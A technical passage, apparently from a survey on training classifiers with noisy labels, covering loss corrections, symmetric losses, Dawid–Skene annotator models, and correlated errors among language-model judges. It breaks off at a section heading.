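Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow the two classes to have different noise rates, which they assume are known. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the student's loss on an input if its label is positive or negative. They replace the loss on a "positive" label with

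[(1 − ε₋) ℓ₊ − ε₊ ℓ₋] / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋),

and the loss on a "negative" label with

[(1 − ε₊) ℓ₋ − ε₋ ℓ₊] / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋).

Suppose ε₊ = 0.4 and ε₋ = 0.1, so the teacher labels 40% of positives as negative and 10% of negatives as positive. The corrected loss is then 1.8ℓ₊ − 0.8ℓ₋ when the teacher's label is positive and 1.2ℓ₋ − 0.2ℓ₊ when it is negative. The teacher labels a true positive correctly with probability 0.6, so its average loss is 0.6(1.8ℓ₊ − 0.8ℓ₋) + 0.4(1.2ℓ₋ − 0.2ℓ₊) = ℓ₊. The average for a true negative is likewise ℓ₋, so the corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels. In the paper's guarantee, the part of the student's excess loss that comes from limited data grows as 1/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋). The number of examples needed therefore grows with the square of that factor, as it does for equal flip rates.

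The proof assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded, so the minus signs can cause trouble. As the student's probability for a memorised "positive" label approaches 1, 1.8ℓ₊ approaches zero while −0.8ℓ₋ falls without limit, so the corrected loss rewards extreme overconfidence.

Natarajan and colleagues also propose a method with no minus signs. If p is the true probability that an input is positive, the teacher labels it "positive" with frequency

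ε₋ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋) p.

A student trained on these labels predicts "positive" when that frequency exceeds one half, which in the example requires p above 0.8. Lowering the cut-off on the noisy frequency to (1 − ε₊ + ε₋)/2, which is 0.35 here, restores the correct decisions. Giving every "positive" label a weight of 0.65 and every "negative" label a weight of 0.35 during training has the same effect.

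Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, let the weight depend on the input too. Write p(k | x) for the true probability of class k and p̃(k | x) for the frequency with which the teacher gives label k. Their importance weight is

β(x, ỹ) = p(ỹ | x) / p̃(ỹ | x).

Multiplying each noisy frequency by its weight gives back the true probability, so the weighted loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. The formula contains the unknown p, but the noise rates make it possible to eliminate it. If ε′ is the rate at which the other class receives the label ỹ, then

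β(x, ỹ) = [p̃(ỹ | x) − ε′] / [(1 − ε₊ − ε₋) p̃(ỹ | x)].

The exact weight is never negative, so a convex loss, which has no false minima, remains convex. Liu and Tao prove that any loss designed for clean labels works with these weights, provided the estimates of p̃ and the noise rates are accurate. Inaccurate estimates can make the weight negative. In the example, every input should get "positive" labels at least 10% of the time, but if a model estimates 8% for some input, the weight is −0.5. Liu and Tao found that taking p̃ from an ordinary probabilistic classifier performed poorly, and they preferred to estimate ratios of probability densities directly.

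### Weighting by correctness is not enough

Weighting each label by the probability that it is correct misled the student when the annotator's thumb rested near the "cat" key. The noise rates show when this happens. For a label k, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(y = k | x, ỹ = k) = (1 − ε_k) p(k | x) / p̃(k | x) = (1 − ε_k) β(x, k),

where ε_k is the rate at which the teacher mislabels class k. The probability of being correct is thus the importance weight multiplied by 1 − ε_k. When all classes have the same noise rate, this factor is the same for every label and has no effect on the best prediction. When the rates differ, it tilts the student against the class that the teacher misses more often.

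Suppose an input's true probability of being positive is 0.55. With the noise rates above, the teacher labels it "positive" with frequency 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.375. The table shows what the student learns to predict under different weights.

| Weighting | Weight on "positive" | Weight on "negative" | Student's probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Probability that the label is correct | 0.88 | 0.648 | 0.449 |
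| Fixed weight for each label | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.527 |
| Importance weight β | 1.467 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Reliability posterior w | 0.733 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Unweighted training and weighting by correctness both give the wrong decision. Importance weighting gives the right decision and the right probability. The fixed weights of Natarajan and colleagues also give the right decision, which is all they are designed to do, but their probability is slightly wrong.

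When training is weighted by correctness, the student predicts "positive" only if 0.6p exceeds 0.9(1 − p), which requires p to be above 0.6. This is a large improvement on unweighted training, where the threshold is 0.8, but the student still mislabels every input with p between 0.5 and 0.6, however much data it is trained on.

The last row of the table follows from the mixture model. Any two-class teacher with ε₊ + ε₋ between 0 and 1 behaves like an annotator who is reliable with probability π = 1 − ε₊ − ε₋ and otherwise answers "positive" with probability ε₋/(ε₊ + ε₋), regardless of the true class. Here π is 0.5, and the careless labels are 20% "positive" and 80% "negative". A true positive then gets the right label with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a true negative with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, as required. The exact reliability posterior is π p(ỹ | x)/p̃(ỹ | x), which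 is the importance weight β times the constant π, so both weights give the same best prediction. Whether the student gets this input right therefore depends on whether the weight is the probability that the label is reliable or the probability that it is correct.

### Forward and backward correction

With more than two classes, the noise rates become a transition matrix T, with an entry T_jk for each true class j and label k. Patrini and colleagues use it in two ways. *Backward correction* lists the student's loss for every possible label and multiplies the list by the inverse of T. It is the multi-class version of the unbiased loss above, and it is unbiased as long as T has an inverse. *Forward correction* leaves the labels alone and passes the student's prediction through the matrix, so that the loss on a label ỹ becomes

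−log Σ_j T_jỹ p_θ(j | x).

The forward loss has a weaker guarantee. Its minimum is in the same place as the clean loss's, but it isn't an unbiased estimate of the clean loss. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequencies of the labels, so the forward loss is lowest when the student's prediction, after passing through T, equals the frequencies of the teacher's labels. If T has an inverse, only the true class probabilities satisfy this condition.

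In practice, the method with the weaker guarantee usually did better. Patrini and colleagues corrupted standard image datasets by changing 60% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as "truck" to "automobile". The table gives test accuracy in percent. The results in the last column use a matrix estimated from the noisy labels.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, no added noise | Cross-entropy | Backward, known T | Forward, known T | Forward, estimated T |
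|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 87.8 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix, forward correction removed nearly all the damage, even though most labels in the affected classes were wrong. Forward and backward correction are both optimal with unlimited data, but backward correction may do worse in practice because inverting the matrix causes numerical problems or makes the loss harder to minimise. The CIFAR results are from single runs.

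These are favourable conditions, because the noise follows the assumed matrix exactly. The gains were much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels. Patrini and colleagues estimated T by comparing noisy and clean labels on 50,000 images, and forward correction then raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Fine-tuning the corrected student on those 50,000 clean labels raised it to 80.4%, so the clean labels helped far more as training data than as a way to measure the noise. One likely reason the correction helped so little is that the real errors depend on the photograph as well as the class.

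### When forward correction is a reliability weight

Suppose the teacher is the annotator of the mixture model, whose careless labels follow u whatever the photograph shows. The transition matrix is then π times the identity matrix, plus (1 − π) times a matrix with u in every row:

T_jk = π·1[j = k] + (1 − π) u(k),

where 1[j = k] equals 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the forward loss gives

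Σ_j T_jỹ p_θ(j | x) = π p_θ(ỹ | x) + (1 − π) u(ỹ) Σ_j p_θ(j | x).

The student's probabilities sum to 1, so the right-hand side is π p_θ(ỹ | x) + (1 − π) u(ỹ), which is the mixture. The forward loss and the mixture loss are therefore the same function, and the gradient of the forward-corrected log-likelihood is w ∇ log p_θ(ỹ | x). Training with reliability weights that are recomputed at every step and treated as constants is forward correction with this matrix.

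Backward correction with the same matrix looks quite different. Its loss on a label works out as

(1/π) [ℓ(ỹ) − (1 − π) Σ_k u(k) ℓ(k)],

where ℓ(k) is the student's ordinary loss on label k. Every label keeps its full influence, and the method subtracts the average loss that careless labels would cause. It removes the noise on average without judging whether any particular label is suspicious.

For a general matrix, differentiating the forward loss gives a sum over all the possible true classes:

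∇ log Σ_j T_jỹ p_θ(j | x) = Σ_j r_j ∇ log p_θ(j | x), with r_j = T_jỹ p_θ(j | x) / Σ_i T_iỹ p_θ(i | x).

By Bayes' rule, r_j is the probability that the true class is j, given the input and the teacher's label. So forward correction trains the student on a *soft label*, a target that divides its probability among several classes.

Reliability weighting is a special case in which part of the soft label has no effect. With the mixture's matrix, the soft label is the teacher's label with weight w plus the student's own current prediction with weight 1 − w. The student's prediction contributes nothing to the gradient, because Σ_j p_θ(j | x) ∇ log p_θ(j | x) is the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. This leaves only the teacher's label, with weight w. Methods that replace the target with a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's prediction therefore have the same gradient as reliability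 weighting if they use w as their confidence in the teacher and treat the prediction as a constant.

A single weight can't reproduce most other soft labels. Suppose an annotator sorting cats, dogs and fish labels 30% of dogs "cat" but makes no other mistakes. The student gives a photograph probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.45 for fish, and the annotator labels it "cat". The soft label is then 0.43 cat, 0.57 dog and 0 fish, which is higher than the student's prediction for both cat and dog and lower only for fish. Any positive weight on the label "cat" raises cat and lowers both dog and fish, so weighting can't raise the student's probability for dog, even though dog is now the most probable answer.

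A weight can have the same effect as the soft label only if seeing "cat" reduces the probabilities of all the other animals in the same proportion, which requires every other animal to be called "cat" at the same rate. If the same holds for every label, the matrix must have the form above, except that π may be negative. With two classes, the condition always holds because there is only one other class. With ten classes, it is restrictive because a transition matrix has 90 free entries, while π and u together have ten.

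Lawrence and Schölkopf (2001), in *Estimating a Kernel Fisher Discriminant in the Presence of Label Noise*, used an early probabilistic version of this approach for two classes. Their method gives each example a probability that the teacher flipped its label. Because there are only two classes, this probability determines the whole soft label. The expectation step updates it by comparing how likely the input is under each class's distribution, which the classifier produces as a by-product. The maximisation step refits the classifier and updates the flip rates.

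Forward correction also shares reliability weighting's weakness when the student can memorise the training set. Zhang and Sabuncu point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) that the corrected loss on each example is then lowest when the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1. This happens even with the true matrix, as long as each label comes most often from its own class.

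### A teacher that is usually wrong

Weighting and the classical corrections differ when the teacher is worse than chance. If a teacher gives the wrong one of two labels 90% of the time, its labels contain as much information as those of a teacher that is wrong 10% of the time, because anyone who knows the error rate can reverse them.

Forward correction does this automatically. If the student assigns both classes equal probability and the teacher labels an example positive, the soft label is 10% positive and 90% negative. The unbiased loss has much the same effect, because the loss on a "positive" label becomes 1.125ℓ₋ − 0.125ℓ₊.

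In the mixture model, π = 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is not a probability. The model can represent an annotator who ignores the input, but not one who reads it and gives the opposite label. The gradient identity still holds algebraically, but the weight is negative and pushes the student away from the label. If π has to be a probability, the closest it can get is zero, which makes every weight zero, and the student learns nothing from the teacher. Assuming a positive π instead may lead the student to learn the reversed labels.

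The same applies with more classes. If a teacher labels cats, dogs and fish and always picks one of the two wrong answers at random, then π = −0.5. Forward correction treats each label as ruling out one animal, while weighting discards the label.

Ignoring the labels is still safer when the noise rate is uncertain. Applying a matrix for 90% errors to a teacher who makes 10% errors reverses a good set of labels, while a weight of zero only discards them. Natarajan et al. and Liu and Tao avoid this problem by assuming that ε₊ + ε₋ < 1.

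### Losses that limit the effect of wrong labels

Another family of methods needs no noise rates at all. A loss is *symmetric* if, for any prediction, its values for all c possible labels add up to the same constant C. Suppose the noise is uniform with rate τ, and let L be the loss on the true label. The losses on the wrong labels then add up to C − L, so the expected loss on the noisy label is

(1 − τ)L + [τ/(c − 1)](C − L) = [1 − cτ/(c − 1)] L + a constant.

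If τ is below (c − 1)/c, minimising the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. Zhang and Sabuncu credit this result to Ghosh and colleagues. It generalises Angluin and Laird's argument, since the number of errors is a symmetric loss. The factor in brackets is also the reliability π of a mixture whose careless labels are spread evenly.

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is symmetric, unlike cross-entropy. For a single label it is proportional to 1 − p_θ(ỹ | x). Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_θ(ỹ | x), so MAE weights each example by the student's probability for its label. Zhang and Sabuncu's *generalised cross-entropy*, (1 − p_θ(ỹ | x)^q)/q, uses the weight p_θ(ỹ | x)^q instead. Setting q = 1 gives MAE, and the loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches zero.

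Huber-type estimators, developed in statistics to handle outliers, treat small errors as usual and cap the influence of large ones. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to classification in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* They found that standard gradient clipping, which limits the size of the whole gradient, doesn't protect even simple models against uniform label noise. Their alternative, a partially Huberised loss, limits only how steeply the loss changes with the student's probability for the given label. It equals cross-entropy when that probability is above a threshold p₀ and is linear below it.

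The table compares the weights at different values of p, the student's probability for the given label. The mixture has π = 0.7 and four equally likely careless labels, and p₀ is 0.107.

| Loss | Weight on the cross-entropy gradient | p = 0.90 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture | πp/[πp + (1 − π)u] | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
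| Partially Huberised | smaller of 1 and p/p₀ | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | p^q | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute error | p | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Truncated generalised cross-entropy | p^q above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture weight can be written as p/(p + p₀), where p₀ = (1 − π)u/π, so it is nearly the same as the partially Huberised loss's weight for very improbable labels. The Huber-type weight is a version of the mixture weight with a sharp corner, whose location can be chosen using π and u. At the other extreme, when π is close to zero and the careless labels are spread evenly, the mixture weight is nearly proportional to p, so MAE behaves like reliability weighting for a teacher who almost always labels carelessly.

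This explains why MAE can be very slow on clean data. An untrained student choosing among 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so every weight starts at about 0.01. In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiment on CIFAR-100 with no added noise, cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data, while MAE's best accuracy in 2,000 passes was 38.3%. A mixture with π = 0.7 doesn't have this problem, because its weight depends on how p compares with the probability of a careless label, and when both are 0.01, the weight is 0.7.

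The last row of the table is a gate that discards labels below a threshold. Zhang and Sabuncu propose it because it tightens their theoretical guarantee. At the start of training, the gate would discard almost every label, so they alternate between choosing which labels to keep and training on them.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) makes a loss symmetric by removing the part that doesn't depend on the label. Doing this to squared error gives a loss equivalent to MAE, and doing it to generalised cross-entropy gives a family of losses that runs from MAE to the *unhinged* loss. MAE is robust because it reduces the gradient on examples the student gets wrong, which may have bad labels. The unhinged loss instead keeps larger gradients on examples the student already gets right, so that these can outweigh the bad ones. Reliability weighting is more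 like MAE, since it also reduces the gradient on examples that may have bad labels.

Symmetric losses are safe against uniform noise but can fail when noise rates are unequal. On the input labeled "positive" 37.5% of the time, the student minimises MAE by giving "positive" a probability of zero, because MAE is always lowest with all the probability on the most common label. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 leads to a probability of 0.15. Both are further from the true 0.55 than the 0.375 that ordinary cross-entropy gives. The guarantee for MAE extends to unequal noise rates only if some student could reach zero loss on clean labels, which requires every input to have one certain answer.

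### Why noisy labels do not reveal the noise rates

Importance weights, forward correction and the mixture weight all need noise rates. One teacher's labels alone, however many there are, can't determine these rates or π in the mixture.

Suppose the frequency of positive labels ranges from 0.1 on some inputs to 0.6 on others. The noise rates could be ε₋ = 0.1 and ε₊ = 0.4, in which case the inputs at the low extreme are certainly negative and those at the high extreme are certainly positive. But any pair of rates with ε₋ no higher than 0.1 and ε₊ no higher than 0.4, including zero for both, fits the labels equally well. For an input with a frequency of 0.375, the true probability of being positive could be anything from 0.31 to 0.63, so the labels don't determine which class is more likely.

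A common way to choose between these explanations is to assume that there are *anchor points*, inputs whose true class is certain. An input that is certainly negative gets "positive" labels only by mistake, so the frequency of "positive" labels at that input is ε₋. Liu and Tao prove that each noise rate is at most the lowest frequency of the corresponding label at any input, and that it equals this frequency if an anchor point exists. They therefore estimate each rate as the lowest predicted frequency in the training set, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance which inputs are anchor points.

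The same reasoning gives the reliability of the annotator with four animals. If some photographs certainly don't show a cat, the lowest frequency of the label "cat" is (1 − π)u(cat). The lowest frequencies of all four labels sum to 1 − π, so if each is 7.5%, 1 − π is 30% and π is 0.7. This works only if careless labels don't depend on the photograph.

To estimate a general matrix, Patrini and colleagues need a perfect example of every class. They train a student on the noisy labels and find the input it labels "cat" with the highest probability. They use its predictions for that input as the matrix's row for cats, then do the same for the other classes. In most experiments they used the 97th percentile instead of the maximum, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a single extreme prediction.

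The noise estimate can be too high or too low. If the clearest positive input is only 90% likely to be positive, its frequency of "positive" labels is 0.55, so ε₊ is estimated as 0.45 instead of 0.4, and the corrected probability for the input at 0.375 becomes 0.61 instead of 0.55. If the student is overconfident, perhaps because it has memorised some labels, it predicts a probability near 1 for its clearest examples. The estimated matrix is then close to the identity, and the correction does almost nothing. Patrini and colleagues describe the assumption that the student models the noisy frequencies accurately as the harder one to justify. Accuracy depended heavily on this assumption in their CIFAR-100 result, at 68.4% with the true matrix and 15.9% with the estimated one.

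Angluin and Laird instead assume that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. Under random flips, the perfect classifier disagrees with the labels at rate η, so the lowest disagreement rate gives the noise rate. Diochnos describes their procedure for finding an upper limit on η. It tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops when the best classifier's disagreement rate is far enough below the current guess. With η = 0.2 and accurate measurements, it rejects 1/4 and accepts 3/8. If no classifier is perfect, the noise rate is again ambiguous. A lowest disagreement rate of 26% could mean a perfect classifier and 26% noise, or a classifier with a 10% error rate and 20% noise.

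*Partial Label Supervision for Agnostic Generative Noisy Label Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual remedies as anchor points, additional constraints on the matrix, and several labels for each example. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) notes that real data often lack anchor points. It estimates the matrix from how often annotators agree with one another, which requires more than one teacher.

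## Estimating reliability from several teachers or a trusted sample

When a teacher's own labels aren't enough to estimate its noise rates, the rates can be estimated from other teachers' labels or from a trusted sample. Other teachers' labels help because the rate at which two teachers agree depends on how accurate each of them is. Neither approach requires a student that already predicts well.

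### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for several teachers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate each observer's error rates in medical records when the patient's true response was unknown. Their model gives each annotator m a separate transition matrix Tᵐ, and d_j is the share of items in class j. The model assumes that, among items of the same class, the annotators err independently.

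EM then alternates two steps. The expectation step computes the probability that item i belongs to class j:

q_i(j) ∝ d_j ∏_m Tᵐ_jk, where k is the label that m gave to item i.

The maximisation step re-estimates each annotator by counting, with every item spread over the classes according to q:

Tᵐ_jk = (sum of q_i(j) over items that m labeled k) / (sum of q_i(j) over all items that m labeled).

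The new d_j is the average of q_i(j).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Cal 60%, for cats and dogs alike. On average, all three agree on 390 photographs, Ana disagrees with the other two on 150, Ben on 190 and Cal on 270. The method estimates each person's accuracy from these counts alone.

EM usually starts from the majority vote. If the majority is always right, Ana has made 150 mistakes, Ben 190 and Cal 270, so their estimated accuracies are 85%, 81% and 73%. Where Ana stands alone, the odds that she is right are then

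(0.85/0.15) × (0.19/0.81) × (0.27/0.73) = 0.49,

which is a probability of 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.22 for Ben when he stands alone, 0.10 for Cal, and 0.98 for a unanimous label. Ana's expected number of correct labels is therefore 0.98 × 390 + 0.33 × 150 + 0.78 × 190 + 0.90 × 270, or about 825. The updated accuracies are 82.5% for Ana, 76.9% for Ben and 66.0% for Cal.

Ana's estimate has moved away from the truth, but Ben's and Cal's have fallen further, so her vote now counts for more relative to theirs. By the sixth expectation step, it outweighs their two votes combined. The estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ana, 70% for Ben and 60% for Cal. Ana's label is then right with probability 0.72 when the other two both disagree with her. Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" method.

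In this example, the final labels are the same as Ana's, which are 90% accurate, compared with 83% for the majority vote. Ben's and Cal's labels still help show which of hers are doubtful. With two classes, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a reliability of π = 0.8. The reliability posterior for Ana's label is 0.86 when Ben and Cal both agree with her and 0.64 when both disagree.

### When agreement reveals accuracy

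In this example there is also a shortcut that shows why the method needs three annotators. Let a, b and c be the accuracies of Ana, Ben and Cal. Ana and Ben agree on 66% of the photographs and disagree on 34%, and with independent errors the difference, 0.32, equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1). For Ana and Cal the difference is 0.16, and for Ben and Cal it is 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

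(2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64,

so a is 0.9. With only Ana and Ben, the single number 0.32 would fit two annotators who are both 78% accurate just as well.

The equation has a second solution, a = 0.1, in which all three annotators are usually wrong and the cat and dog classes are swapped. Ruling it out takes an outside assumption, such as that annotators are right more often than not. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the general conditions. Three annotators must label enough of the same items, and their transition matrices must be invertible. Data on pairs of annotators are enough if every class has annotators who recognise it almost perfectly. Even then, EM may stop at a local optimum, so its starting point matters.

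Ibrahim and colleagues report the percentage of wrong labels on three datasets from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | With item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85 | 30.02 | 30.89 |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.29 | 12.03 | 8.33 |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.31 | 7.25 | 7.50 |

The last column comes from a model that lets an annotator's error rates vary from item to item. It adds a score for the item to a score for the annotator. With two classes, the sum can serve as the log-odds of a correct label. Ana's score is then log 9, or 2.2. On a photograph with a score of −1.5, her accuracy falls to 67% and Ben's to 34%, so the model can represent trick photographs that fool most people. A well-known alternative, GLAD (for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties"),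 multiplies ability by easiness. A hard item then lowers a competent annotator's accuracy towards chance but not below it.

Modeling item difficulty adds at least one unknown per item, and a few labels per item aren't enough to estimate it well. It helped a good deal on Bluebird, which has 39 annotators for only 108 items, but slightly increased the errors on the other two datasets.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) analyses the version of Dawid–Skene with two classes and one accuracy per annotator. With a suitable starting point, its error rate falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows. Its advantage over majority voting is largest when most annotators guess at random. For example, if 10,000 people label every item, 100 of them perfectly and the rest by flipping a coin, the majority is wrong about 16%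 of the time, whereas Dawid–Skene can identify the 100 accurate annotators and rely on their labels.

Gao and Zhou also describe a case in which majority voting is better than Dawid–Skene. Half the annotators are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, while the other half do the reverse. Dawid–Skene gives most of the weight to the first half, even on the rare items, where they are guessing. Majority voting weights both halves equally and gets the rare items right far more often. A student trained on the Dawid–Skene labels would therefore get its worst targets on the type of input with the fewest examples.

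### Learning the student and the annotators together

The Dawid–Skene model ignores the photograph, which makes its targets too uncertain. If only Ana labels a set of obvious cat photographs, 90% of them get a target of 0.9 for "cat" and 10% get a target of 0.1. A student trained on these targets learns to predict 0.82, although the right answer is 1.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, solve this by using the student's prediction for each input in place of the overall class share. With two classes, they describe each annotator by *sensitivity*, which is 1 − ε₊, and *specificity*, which is 1 − ε₋. The expectation step computes the probability that an example is positive as

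μ = A p / [A p + B (1 − p)].

Here p is the student's probability of the positive class, A is the probability of all the annotators' labels if the example is positive, and B is their probability if it is negative. The maximisation step trains the student on μ as a soft label and recalculates each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, counting each example as μ of a positive example and 1 − μ of a negative one.

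On the log-odds scale, each annotator's vote has a weight equal to the log-odds of their sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity. An expert with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 gets a weight of 5.1. A novice with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.58 gets 0.5, so about ten such novices have the same total weight as one expert.

Raykar and colleagues tested the method on medical images whose true labels came from biopsies. The table gives the student's AUC, which is the probability that the student ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

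| Data and annotators | Majority vote | Joint estimation | Biopsy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2 simulated experts and 3 novices | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Mammograms, 1 simulated expert and 7 novices | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| Breast MRI, 4 real radiologists | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.909 |

Joint estimation removed most of the damage in all three cases. In another simulation with five radiologists, it reached an AUC of 0.905, against 0.884 for estimating the labels first and then training the student. The mammogram tests favour the method, because the simulated radiologists follow its assumptions exactly and the AUC is measured on the training examples. The MRI test is more realistic, but it has only 75 lesions, 28 of them malignant.

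In joint estimation, the student's prediction counts as one more vote on the correct label. A confident wrong prediction lowers the estimated accuracy of the annotators who contradict it, though the labels of several good annotators can outvote it.

### One label per item

Collecting several labels per item multiplies the cost of annotation. With only one label per item, however, plain EM fails at the start, because the majority vote is the label itself and every annotator appears perfect.

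*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with the student's predictions. It first trains the student on the raw labels, then treats the student's predictions as the truth to estimate each annotator's transition matrix, and then retrains the student using those matrices. Suppose there are ten classes and the first student is 80% accurate. An annotator who always labels correctly agrees with it 80% of the time, while one who guesses agrees 10% of the time. A few hundred labels from each are enough to tell them apart, even though the student's predictions are too inaccurate to show whether any single label is correct.

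The comparison fails if the student memorises its training labels, because it then agrees with every annotator. Khetan and colleagues therefore require a student that fits correct labels much better than wrong ones. They prove that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times when the annotators' quality is above a threshold. Their experiments on image datasets supported this when the annotation budget was fixed and unlabelled data was free.

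Retraining weights the loss for each possible class by the probability of that class given the label and the annotator. These weights are between 0 and 1, unlike those in the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues. For an annotator who is right 55% of the time on both classes, the unbiased loss uses weights of 5.5 and −4.5, while this method uses 0.55 and 0.45 if the classes are equally common.

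This stability comes with the same excessive caution as in Dawid–Skene, which can change decisions when a class is rare. Suppose 10% of examples are positive, ε₊ is 0.4 and ε₋ is 0.1. A "positive" label then produces a target of 0.40 and a "negative" label a target of 0.05, so even inputs that are certainly positive have an average target of 0.26. A student that learns these averages still ranks positives above negatives, but it never predicts "positive" with a cut-off of one half.

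### Annotators who copy each other

All of these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, which is only justified if annotators err independently. Suppose Dan replaces Ben but copies every label from Cal, who is right 60% of the time. Ana is still right 90% of the time, and she agrees with Cal on 58% of the photographs. Cal and Dan always form a majority, so EM starts with an accuracy of 100% for both of them and 58% for Ana. EM keeps these estimates because they fit the three sets of labels perfectly. The final labels are Cal's, and 40% of them are wrong.

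Teachers' labels are often correlated even when no teacher copies another. Raykar and colleagues point out that almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so agreement on easy cases is weak evidence of skill on hard ones. Annotators with the same training may also miss the same things.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a remedy that groups annotators by how their answers correlate, estimates one collective answer per group, and then combines the groups' answers. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this improved both majority voting and Dawid–Skene. It can't help in the example with Dan, though, because treating him and Cal as one annotator leaves only two, which is too few to work out who is accurate.

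### Language models as annotators

Independence is especially doubtful when the annotators are language models, which often share training data and methods. A common measure of the problem is the effective number of annotators,

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors. However many annotators there are, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ.

Three studies apply this formula to language models that judge texts or labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asks models whether one sentence follows from another and compares their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that checks synthetic labels for online shopping.

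| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 3 leading models from different providers | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A method that assumes independence would therefore be overconfident and give these labels weights close to the maximum. Some of the errors may be legitimate readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human majority was the only standard for correctness.

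Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. More accurate models may even share more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were 91–93% accurate, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Varying the prompt doesn't replace independent judges either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes of prompt or model could shift annotation results by 12 to 85 percentage points, but answers can vary this much and still share the same mistakes.

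In Kohli's tests, better aggregation recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. On the main dataset, majority voting was 72.0% accurate, Dawid–Skene 70.7%, and voting weighted by each judge's measured accuracy 72.2%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second dataset, Dawid–Skene was 89.5% accurate and majority voting 88.7%. The best single judge matched or beat the panel almost everywhere. However, the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members, so a low effective number of judges doesn't by itself make a panel useless.

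Kohli mentions CARE, a 2025 method that models the correlations between judges and reduces aggregation errors by up to 25%, but doubts that it can overcome the problem, because the correlations are nearly as high between model families as within them. Hossain and colleagues had some success mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three of the leading models on their own reached 93.3%, so greater independence doesn't always improve accuracy.

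They also show that the average correlation can mislead, because when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average may fall while majority decisions get worse. They mainly recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

### Setting the step size from trusted labels

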